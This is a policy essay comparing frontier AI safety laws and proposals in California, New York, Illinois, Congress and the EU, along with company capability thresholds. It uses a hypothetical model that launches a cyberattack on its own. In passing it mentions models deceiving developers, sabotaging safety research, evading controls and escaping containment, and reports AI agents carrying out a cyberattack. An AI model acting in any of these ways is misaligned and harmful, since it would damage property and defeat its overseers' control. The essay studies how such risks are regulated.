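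The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. That is less than 1% of the cost of a training run at the compute threshold, which was about $140 million at the prices used earlier. An earlier draft allowed $10 million. SB 1047, the broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of a model's training compute for a first offence and 30% for later ones, or $14 million and $42 million for the same run. The penalty clause in SB 53 applies only to large developers. A frontier developer with revenue of $400 million has to report incidents, but faces no fine under that clause if it conceals one.

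### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The final version dropped a ban on releasing models that posed a risk of critical harm, which AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) lists among the original provisions. It also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, so a first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

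Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third state law of its kind and the first to require independent audits. The bill had passed the state senate 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
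| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
| Framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" each subject | "In detail" how it "handles" each subject | How the developer "approaches" each subject |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Quarterly, or as the developer specifies | Quarterly, or as the regulator agrees | Quarterly, or as the regulator agrees |
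| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The deadlines differ in when they start as well as in length. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72 hours begin when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, and Illinois uses almost the same wording. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that spends three weeks confirming its suspicions could argue that the period had not yet started.

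New York also creates an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the act. Large developers pay for the office, which can write regulations to implement the act and consider additional reporting requirements. California gives no agency comparable power over frameworks.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* differs in substance mainly by requiring audits. Every year a large developer must hire an outside auditor, who sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the law's framework and transparency requirements. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The company publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. However, the company chooses the auditor, so an auditor that hopes to be rehired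 has some reason to be lenient.

Qualified auditors may also be scarce. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while AI safety researchers may have no experience with formal audits.

### The incentive to write vague rules

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, finish similar models in the same week. In each company's tests, volunteers with no biology training use the model to complete 30% of the steps needed to make a dangerous virus. Each company gives outside testers two days to try to defeat its model's safeguards, then releases the model.

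Alder promises in its framework that if novices complete more than 20% of the steps, it will not release the model until outside testers have spent three weeks attacking its safeguards. Birch sets its threshold at "significant" biological assistance, as judged by its own experts, and promises "appropriate" safeguards above it. Alder has broken the law and could have to pay up to $1 million. Birch has probably complied, provided that its experts made a judgement and the company reported the results honestly. Under negligence law, the question for both companies would be whether two days of testing was reasonable after a result of 30%.

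Alder's lawyers will conclude that the company's mistake was to promise three weeks. Alder could have avoided the violation by replacing the promise with Birch's wording before the release, and it will be tempted to do so before the next one. Birch has no legal reason to be more specific, since each precise promise creates another way to break the law. The fine is too small to matter much to either company, but if Alder is found to have violated a safety law, it could lose customers and plaintiffs could gain useful evidence.

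Developers also have reasons to make their frameworks specific. A framework with no recognisable thresholds might not meet SB 53's requirements. The main developers also published frameworks before any state required them, partly to show customers, employees and governments that they were careful. But a company can look careful by publishing a long document that leaves key terms to its own judgement.

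The first well-known dispute under SB 53 was over ambiguous wording of this kind. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity risk category in the company's framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of omitting safeguards that the framework required for such models. The safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only when a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it.

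OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. If the clarification changed the rule, it was a modification, and OpenAI had to publish a revised framework with a justification. If it only explained the rule, it is still unclear whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure that ability, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts.

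The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, and California does not appear to have collected a penalty under SB 53 since then. In November 2026, the state sued OpenAI over a cyberattack by its AI agents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair-competition and public-nuisance law in its caption, but it also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. A court can order a company to change its conduct under those older laws, whereas the only penalty SB 53 sets for breaking a framework is a fine.

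### Why legislators left the thresholds to developers

The dispute over long-range autonomy also helps explain why California did not write the thresholds itself. If OpenAI cannot measure an ability in its own model, legislators could hardly have set the right threshold for it a year earlier. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by nearly 100 experts, on this "evidence dilemma". Rules based on limited evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence could leave society unprepared for a sudden jump in capabilities. Newsom had also made clear when he vetoed SB 1047 that he would not accept strict requirements without more evidence.

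A company can revise its framework within weeks when a new test becomes available, and it knows things about its models that regulators don't. The governor's working group compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which concealed what they knew about lung cancer, and SB 53 makes that kind of concealment unlawful. The law also binds companies to promises they could previously have abandoned whenever a competitor released something better. A court can check whether Alder gave its testers the promised three weeks without deciding how much testing a reasonable developer would do.

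These are good reasons to let developers propose thresholds, but weaker reasons to let them make the final decision, because a developer does not bear all the harm from a catastrophe. In the earlier example, a missed danger was 49 times as bad for society as a needless restriction, which justified restricting a model at a 2% chance of danger. If bankruptcy limits the developer's loss to a fifth of the harm from a missed danger, but the developer bears all the harm from a needless restriction, a missed danger is only 9.8 times as bad for the developer. A purely self-interested developer would then restrict its model only when the chance of danger exceeds about 9%. Even if the developer wrote a precise, honest framework and followed it fully, the framework would still permit releases that are too dangerous for society.

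The Illinois audits will not correct this. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the audits test whether companies comply with their own standards. They will usefully make it harder for a company to ignore its framework. But they will also make precise promises riskier, because an auditor can detect Alder's two days of testing more easily than a poor judgement by Birch's experts.

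New York's office is better placed to deal with vagueness. It could issue a regulation defining "in detail", for example by requiring companies to state, for every threshold, the test used and the score that triggers action. Since companies generally publish one framework for all their models, this rule could also improve the documents that California and Illinois rely on. Birch would have to publish the score that triggers action, but it could still set that score at 90%.

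## Unacceptable risk: legal tests for blocking a model

Federal and state lawmakers have tried, in several bills, to specify how much catastrophic risk is too much instead of leaving that to developers. These bills would let an official or a court stop a model that exceeds the limit. The European Union already has the power to stop a model. The tests differ in how likely the harm must be, whether the model's benefits count, who decides, and who has to prove the case.

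To see how the tests differ, suppose a company is about to release a model called Cedar. There is a 1% chance that within a year Cedar, acting without human direction, will carry out a cyberattack that destroys $10 billion of property, which is an expected loss of $100 million. Cedar's expected benefits over the same year are $2 billion. For $5 million the company could add a monitoring system that would halve the chance of the attack, reducing the expected loss by $50 million, but it has decided not to.

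### Reasonable care and unreasonable risk

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill required developers to take reasonable care not to produce a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, such as an attack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. Before training a model, the developer had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. A separate clause prohibited developers from releasing the model, or using it for much beyond training and testing, while an unreasonable risk remained.

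An earlier version had required "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. Legislators changed this to reasonable care shortly before the final vote, after Anthropic and others asked for amendments. Under the new standard, a court would have judged the developer's effort rather than the result. It would have considered the quality of the safety protocol, whether the company had followed it, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the company had investigated the risks.

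The attorney general would have had to prove that a violation was more likely than not, the ordinary civil standard. The disaster itself would not have had to be likely, so a court could have found a 1% risk unreasonable. Before any harm occurred, the attorney general could have asked for an injunction, but could have collected the main penalties only if the violation created an imminent risk to public safety.

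Cedar's developer would probably fail this test, because it left out a monitoring system that would save ten times what it costs. With the system installed, the remaining expected loss would be $50 million. The developer could eliminate that loss only by withholding the model and giving up $2 billion of benefits, which reasonable care probably doesn't require.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban depended on the remaining risk, not the developer's effort, so a company that had taken every sensible precaution could still have broken the law. The ban also covered the company's own use of the model, except for training, testing and legal compliance.

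The New York bill was more lenient toward developers when people misused a model. Harm done by a human attacker counted only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor in it, the attack was a foreseeable and "probable consequence" of that conduct, and the developer could reasonably have prevented it. If Cedar's 1% risk had come from criminals instead of from the model acting alone, the company could have argued that an attack with a 1% chance was not a probable consequence of its conduct.

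Neither state defined "unreasonable", and American law has used "unreasonable risk" in two conflicting senses. The Toxic Substances Control Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency restrict chemicals that pose an unreasonable risk. Until 2016 the agency had to weigh a chemical's dangers against the cost of restricting it. The agency spent ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos, but in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban, partly because the agency had not shown that less burdensome measures would be inadequate. Since Congress amended the statute in 2016, the agency has had to decide whether a risk is unreasonable without considering costs.

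Under the older meaning, Cedar with its monitoring system would have been legal in New York, because its benefits are forty times the remaining expected loss. Under the newer meaning, a court would have had to decide whether a 0.5% chance of a $10 billion attack was too great a risk regardless of the benefits, and the bill set no threshold. The company would have learned the answer only after releasing the model. That is a serious defect in a ban with a maximum penalty of $10 million for a first violation. Legislators could have fixed it by choosing one of the two meanings, but they removed the ban instead.

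### Benefits against risk in the FRONTIER Act

Representative Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Unlike the two state bills, it defines how much risk is acceptable. The bill treats a developer's precautions as adequate if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and magnitude of both.

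Cedar passes easily because its benefits of $2 billion outweigh its expected loss of $100 million. It would pass at any chance of attack below 20%. This cut-off is B/L from the Hand formula, where B is the burden of a restriction, measured here as the lost benefits, and L is the loss if an attack happens.

However, Cedar passes even without its monitoring system. A negligence court asks whether each further precaution is worth its cost, but the FRONTIER definition, read literally, compares total benefits with total risk. The more useful a model is, the more safeguards its developer can omit, even cheap ones, and still have acceptable precautions. With benefits of $11 billion, Cedar would pass even if the $10 billion attack were certain.

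The result also depends on the baseline for measuring benefits, which the bill doesn't specify. Suppose Cedar's users could get $1.9 billion of its $2 billion in benefits from models already on sale. Cedar then adds only $100 million, which equals its expected loss, so it fails. With the monitoring system, it would add $95 million against an expected loss of $50 million and pass. Counting only the added benefits is better economics, but it would make the test much stricter for a model that slightly improves on its predecessor, so a developer will prefer to count the total.

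Large loss of life changes the result far more than either choice. If the 1% risk were of a pandemic that killed a million people, and each death counted as a $10 million loss (somewhat less than American agencies use), the expected loss would be $100 billion. Cedar's $2 billion of benefits could justify such a risk only if its probability were below 0.02%, or one in 5,000. No current method can measure a probability that small for an AI model, so for the worst dangers the verdict would depend mainly on whose judgement the law relies on.

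The bill gives that judgement to independent verification organisations, private bodies licensed by the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. To get a licence, an applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for the tests and measurements it will use. The Under Secretary must find every part of the plan adequate. Each very large developer must hire a verifier and give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The verifier reports at least every six months on the developer's precautions, including those for models the developer uses only internally, and must report within seven days if new information overturns an earlier favourable finding.

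A verifier that approves dangerous models can lose its licence, unless it identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. It faces few other penalties, because the bill makes verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophes except where wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. Immunity may be necessary to get anyone to take the job, since a single suit over a $10 billion attack would bankrupt most auditors. But the developer still chooses and pays the verifier, so the system relies heavily on the Under Secretary's willingness to revoke licences.

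The bill does not directly prohibit a developer from releasing a model that fails the assessment. The developer has two weeks to tell the verifier what it will do about the recommendations. The verifier then gives an opinion on whether that is enough, which the developer passes to the Under Secretary's office. The fines of up to $1 million a day are for refusing access, missing reports or misrepresenting facts. The Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, which might make some recommendations binding. They must also set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which might rule out a threshold like Birch's. Until those rules exist, a developer could receive a bad report, promise modest changes and carry on.

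### The power to suspend a model

The bill gives only the Secretary of Commerce the power to stop a model, and the test for doing so is different. The Secretary may suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". The definition does not include benefits, although the Secretary may choose not to act against a model with large benefits.

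The definition can be read broadly. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster, so a present catastrophic risk is one that exists now, even if the disaster is years away. On that reading, Cedar presents an imminent catastrophic risk on the day of its release, provided that a 1% chance of a $10 billion attack is material. The word "imminent" would add almost nothing to the test. A court might well reject this reading, because the bill treats these orders as emergency measures and lets the Secretary skip advance notice only when the danger is too close to allow it. On the narrower reading, the Secretary would need evidence that Cedar was likely to attack soon, and a 1% chance spread over a year would not be enough.

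The bill's list of dangers is also slightly wider than California's. It includes help with developing or releasing a "cyber weapon" if that help is not publicly available, so it would cover some of the human-directed attacks that SB 53 leaves out.

An order starts as a provisional one, which the Secretary can issue on a preliminary judgement and which lasts up to 45 days. The company has ten days to request a hearing, where the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, though the Secretary may appoint the hearing officer. Except on constitutional claims, the company cannot go to court until the Secretary issues a final order, which requires written findings and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only with new findings based on the facts at the time of renewal. A federal court in Washington can set a final order aside if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise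 unlawful. Under this deferential standard, the judge asks only whether the Secretary considered the evidence and reached a rational conclusion.

Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Orders also cover later versions of the model and, unless the Secretary decides otherwise, new models trained substantially on its outputs. This prevents a company from escaping an order by distilling the suspended model into a new one.

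Suspending Cedar entirely for 45 days would cost about $250 million in benefits and avoid only about $12 million of expected damage. But the bill also lets the Secretary restrict a model for particular users or uses, or until specified safeguards are in place. Prohibiting Cedar's use without the monitoring system would cost $5 million and save $50 million. If the risk counted as imminent, the Secretary could therefore use the emergency power to require this cheap precaution, which the verifier's test lets the company omit.

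*congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, a commentary on LessWrong, objects that under the bill the government "can see a lot, but still only act on large events". Three of the four kinds of incident that developers must report involve no harm, such as unauthorised access to a model's weights, but the government can suspend a model only when there is a prospect of mass casualties or very large damage. A regulator could receive ten reports of a model evading its developer's controls and be unable to order a pause until the danger looked catastrophic and close. Reading "present" broadly would remove most of this gap, but would also give the Secretary authority over almost any frontier model with a material risk.

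Congress has not enacted the FRONTIER Act. Kelley (2026) reported in late August, in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, that Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a September markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. He also wanted to add rules on containing models, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by 17 September, but none had reached the House floor. If the FRONTIER Act is not enacted before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

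### Anthropic's draft and the role of the courts

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately among lawmakers. Under the draft, a federal court would decide whether to block a model. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the court could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, reached the casualty or damage figures in California's law, and came from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to petition the court and make the case itself, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

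Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or outside evaluators. It would also have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objects that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

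The omission may matter less than it seems, because a judge would presumably weigh these harms only after finding an imminent risk of catastrophe. But the omission could still decide a close case. If a judge finds a 10% chance of Cedar's attack next month, the company can cite a clause requiring the court to count the company's losses, while Commerce has no matching clause for the potential victims. If the chance is 1% over a year, the judge would probably never weigh these harms, because Commerce could not show that the danger was imminent.

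Critics also object to how the draft treats evaluators. Evaluators would register with Commerce and would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, as under the FRONTIER Act, but they would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Commerce could not respond by setting standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, because the draft does not authorize it to.

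Like the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on frontier AI. The most serious objection to the draft is that it would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks the draft would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a dangerous model. If so, more dangerous models would go unblocked under the draft than with no federal law.

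One reason to involve a court before the government shuts down a product is that a Secretary could invent an emergency to punish a company that had annoyed the president. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company might wait 45 days before a judge could consider whether the order was justified. Hashim himself says "a capricious executive branch" has targeted the company that wrote the draft. He also says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and AI systems that automate AI research.

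Those worries are a better reason to give companies quick access to a judge than to deny the government deference. Judges have no laboratory of their own, so they would have to choose between the company's experts and the government's. The company would also know far more about the model than anyone else in the courtroom. As a compromise, Commerce could act first but have to defend its order in court within a few days, and judges could review the order more closely if there were signs of political motives.

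Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it. He suggested that later policy proposals would address some of the other complaints. He did not offer to drop the requirement that Commerce go to court first.

### The Senate's duty of care

Senate negotiators have been discussing a test closer to SB 1047's. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The talks involve the majority leader, John Thune, the Commerce Committee chairman, Ted Cruz, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, who wants developers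 to work with government experts to test their models.

Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary could also ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. In an ordinary negligence case, an injured person has to prove that the company was careless, but here the company would have to show that it had been careful before anyone was hurt. Cedar's developer would have no good explanation for refusing to spend $5 million to save an expected $50 million.

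A duty to act with the goal of preventing catastrophe does not determine how much risk may remain once the company has acted reasonably. The power to block a model would need its own test, and the senators were still debating how far that power should go. If they also used the duty of care as the test for blocking a model, the government could block Cedar only until the company installed the monitor.

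The senators have not agreed on a text. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Cruz and Klobuchar ruled out committee action before the November election. Cruz said any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that in October the senior Democrat on the committee published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks, and a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier to sue developers.

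### A ban on listed traits

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with one of several listed "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law, and Sanders called for a ban again in a Senate speech in early December.

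Once a system has a listed trait, its probability of causing harm and its benefits no longer matter. This clause would block Cedar for having any of the traits, despite its $2 billion of benefits, but not for its 1% chance of a cyberattack alone. Traits can be easier to test for than risks. For example, an inspector might establish whether a model can copy itself to another computer without estimating the chance that it will.

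A ban of this kind makes sense if every system with the trait is too dangerous to allow. Suppose missing a dangerous system would be bad enough to justify blocking any system with at least a 0.01% chance of ending in disaster. If every superintelligent system has at least that chance, there is no need to assess each one. Many people who expect superintelligence to escape human control hold a view like this.

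The argument is weaker for precursors, because a system can show an early sign of a dangerous ability without having the ability itself. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would make existing systems illegal. If so, the bill would restrict many models whose risks people currently tolerate. Supporters could reply that the list has to include early signs because a ban that waits for superintelligence would come too late.

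In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. That ban would allow most existing uses of AI, but it would still have to distinguish a model that helps engineers write training code from one that designs its own successor. AI companies already use models for much of this work, so the distinction would have to depend on how much of it the AI does or how closely people supervise it.

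### The European acceptance test

Of these tests, only the EU's is in force. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks, but it does not define an acceptable level. Most leading developers have agreed to follow the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Meta refused to sign it. A company that has not signed must show that it complies with the Act by other adequate means.

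The code's Safety and Security chapter requires a developer to divide each systemic risk into measurable tiers. The tiers must be based on what a model can do, can also use estimates of the risk, and must include at least one that the model has not reached. The developer has to explain why its method makes the risk acceptable and leave a safety margin in case its tests are wrong or its safeguards work less well than expected. It may continue developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it, and then assess the risk again.

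Under the code, the company judges its own model, as it does under California's law, but its criteria must be "appropriate" and it must justify them to the Commission's AI Office, which could reject a threshold like Birch's. The code's tiers concern only danger, and developers don't have to weigh benefits against risks, though a company that sets its own criteria has some room to consider benefits.

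The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. It can demand documents and test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If its evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw the model or recall it, where necessary and appropriate. A developer that refuses could be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

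None of these provisions sets a minimum probability. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, so a small chance of a very large disaster can count. The danger also doesn't have to be imminent, which makes the European power easier to use against a slow or uncertain threat than either of the American emergency powers. This flexibility makes it harder for a company to predict when the Commission will step in.

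### Cedar under each test

| Test | Do benefits count? | Who has to convince whom | Cedar without the monitor | Cedar with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes, in judging what care is reasonable | Attorney general, a court | Fails | Probably passes |
| RAISE Act's original ban (dropped) | Unclear | Attorney general, a court | Probably fails | Passes if benefits count |
| FRONTIER Act, verifier's assessment | Yes, total against total | Developer, a licensed verifier | Passes | Passes |
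| FRONTIER Act, emergency order | At the Secretary's discretion | Secretary, a deferential court | Secretary could restrict it on the broad reading of "present" | Same, but with a weaker case |
| Anthropic's draft | Yes, as harm from the order | Commerce Department, a court that owes it no deference | Stays available | Stays available |
| Senate duty of care (no agreed text) | Undecided | Developer, Commerce Secretary | Probably fails | Probably passes |
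| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No | Government, that the model has a listed trait | Depends only on its traits | Depends only on its traits |
| EU Code of Practice and AI Act | Not expressly | Developer, the AI Office | Depends on the developer's tiers and the Commission's view of them | Same, with a stronger case for acceptance |

The missing monitor decides the outcome under the tests of care but has no effect on the FRONTIER Act's assessment. Congress could remove this difference by adding a few words that require both that the benefits outweigh the risk and that the developer take every precaution worth its cost.

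The table assumes that everyone accepts the 1% figure. Suppose instead that the company's tests put the chance of an attack within a year at 1%, but a government laboratory's put it at 30%. The cut-off in the FRONTIER Act's assessment is 20%, so Cedar would pass on the company's figure and fail on the laboratory's. The verifier would have to decide which tests were better. If the Secretary relied on the 30% figure to suspend Cedar, a court would probably uphold the order if it accepted that the danger was imminent and the laboratory's methods were sound. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge who found the two estimates equally convincing would have to leave Cedar on the market, because Commerce would not have proved its case. In Europe, the company would have to explain why its safety margin was wide enough when another competent laboratory had found thirty times the risk.

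## Capability thresholds in company safety frameworks

Nobody can measure a figure like Cedar's 1% chance of a cyberattack, so any test that relies on one is hard to apply. AI companies mostly avoid this problem in their frameworks by using capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do instead of how likely it is to cause harm. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, lists other promises that recur across the frameworks, such as testing models in a way that doesn't underestimate their capabilities.

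### From a danger to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical, for each danger it tracks. For biology and chemistry, OpenAI set the High threshold at the ability that would make terrorist attacks with known biological or chemical agents much more likely. A model reaches it by giving people with only a basic technical background "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create such an agent. "Counterfactual" means compared with what they could do without the model, using only the tools available in 2021. If OpenAI instead compared each new model with the previous year's, ten models in a row could add a lot of danger in total while each seemed to add only a little.

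OpenAI next tests for the ability, starting with automated tests. Each has a preset score that suggests the model may have reached the threshold. Experts can follow up with slower studies, including laboratory trials. The company tests a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because a determined attacker may get past the refusals, and gives it the best available tools. It treats the result as a minimum estimate of the model's ability, since people keep finding ways to get more out of an existing model.

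The last step is to set safeguards for each level. A model at the High level needs protection against misuse before release and stronger security while OpenAI is developing it. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards against severe harm during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

OpenAI tracks only three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. To be tracked, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California law sets its threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or gravely injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that could help someone kill 500 people might therefore pose a catastrophic risk under California law without meeting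 OpenAI's definition of severe harm, though the company has other safety measures for smaller harms.

The thresholds also vary in precision. "Meaningful" assistance leaves a lot to judgement. One of the Critical tests for AI research is much more exact. A model meets it by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. A company using only this test would not learn that progress had become dangerously fast until months after it had. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with a vaguer one that might give earlier warning, a "superhuman research-scientist agent".

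OpenAI set no threshold for long-range autonomy, the ability at issue in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, because it thought its understanding of the danger was too immature. The ambiguity in that dispute comes from the layout of a table. For models with High cyber capability, the requirements column lists safeguards against a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developer did not intend) for any large-scale internal use. Long-range autonomy appears in the next column, which describes the risk. A reader of the requirements column alone will agree with the Midas Project, but someone who reads both columns together can reach OpenAI's conclusion.

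### One threshold at three companies

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework both include a threshold for models that would help people make biological weapons, as does OpenAI's framework.

| | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Anthropic, version 3 (February 2026) | Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Meaningful help, compared with 2021 tools, that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats | Significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds in making or obtaining, and using, chemical or biological weapons | Help to groups with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
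| What crossing requires | Protection against misuse before release, and security controls during development | Protection against misuse and against theft of the model | A reviewed argument, before release, that the remaining risk is acceptable, and stronger security |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group; the board can reverse the decision | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal governance councils |
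| Who can change the rule | The chief executive or a delegate, after advice from the same group | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some directors | Google, which reviews the framework periodically |

OpenAI and Anthropic define their thresholds by what a particular kind of person could do with the model's help. Google defines its threshold by additional expected harm, where expected harm is probability multiplied by severity, as in Hand's formula. This is closer to what society cares about, but it depends on the probability that nobody can measure. To apply the threshold, Google's staff have to work through specific scenarios and estimate how much the model changes each one.

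Differences in wording could determine whether a model crosses a company's threshold. Suppose a model is no use to novices but halves the time that a small group with one trained biologist would need to make a known biological agent. That plausibly crosses Google's threshold but doesn't clearly cross either of OpenAI's. OpenAI's High threshold covers help to novices, and its Critical threshold covers help to experts making something new, or a model that does the whole job itself. OpenAI could answer that a trained biologist was already dangerous in 2021. That is a reason to count only the danger a model adds, but halving the time would add some.

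Most of the people who judge whether a model has crossed a threshold work for the company that wants to sell it. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results, but the company's leadership appoints the group's members and can make decisions without it. The board can reverse a decision, and employees may request a summary of the results, so a bad decision would be hard to keep secret inside the company. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had divided the work of its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, among other teams. OpenAI denied that it had disbanded the team (TNW, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026).

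### Shown, or not ruled out

A company also has to decide how much evidence it needs before adding safeguards. It can add them once tests show that a model has a dangerous ability, or as soon as tests fail to rule the ability out. These standards lead to different decisions only when the evidence is unclear, because then only the second calls for safeguards.

A model that fails a test for a dangerous ability may still have that ability. Suppose a model would succeed at a dangerous task on 3% of attempts, and that the attempts are independent. If the company lets it try 20 times, the chance that it fails every time is 0.97^20, or about 54%. An attacker who ran the same model 100 times would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

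Suppose a company has ten models with ambiguous test results, each with a 20% chance of having a dangerous capability. If it waits for proof before adding safeguards, it will release an average of two dangerous models without the safeguards they need (false negatives), whereas adding safeguards to all ten will needlessly restrict an average of eight harmless models (false positives). If a needless restriction does one unit of harm and a missed danger does 49, waiting does an average of 98 units of harm, compared with 8 for adding safeguards.

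In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under what it calls AI Safety Level 3 protections, although it had not determined that the model had crossed the biological threshold. It used these protections because it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. In one trial, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who used Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. The effect was too large to dismiss, but the trial tested only written plans, so it couldn't show that novices would succeed in practice.

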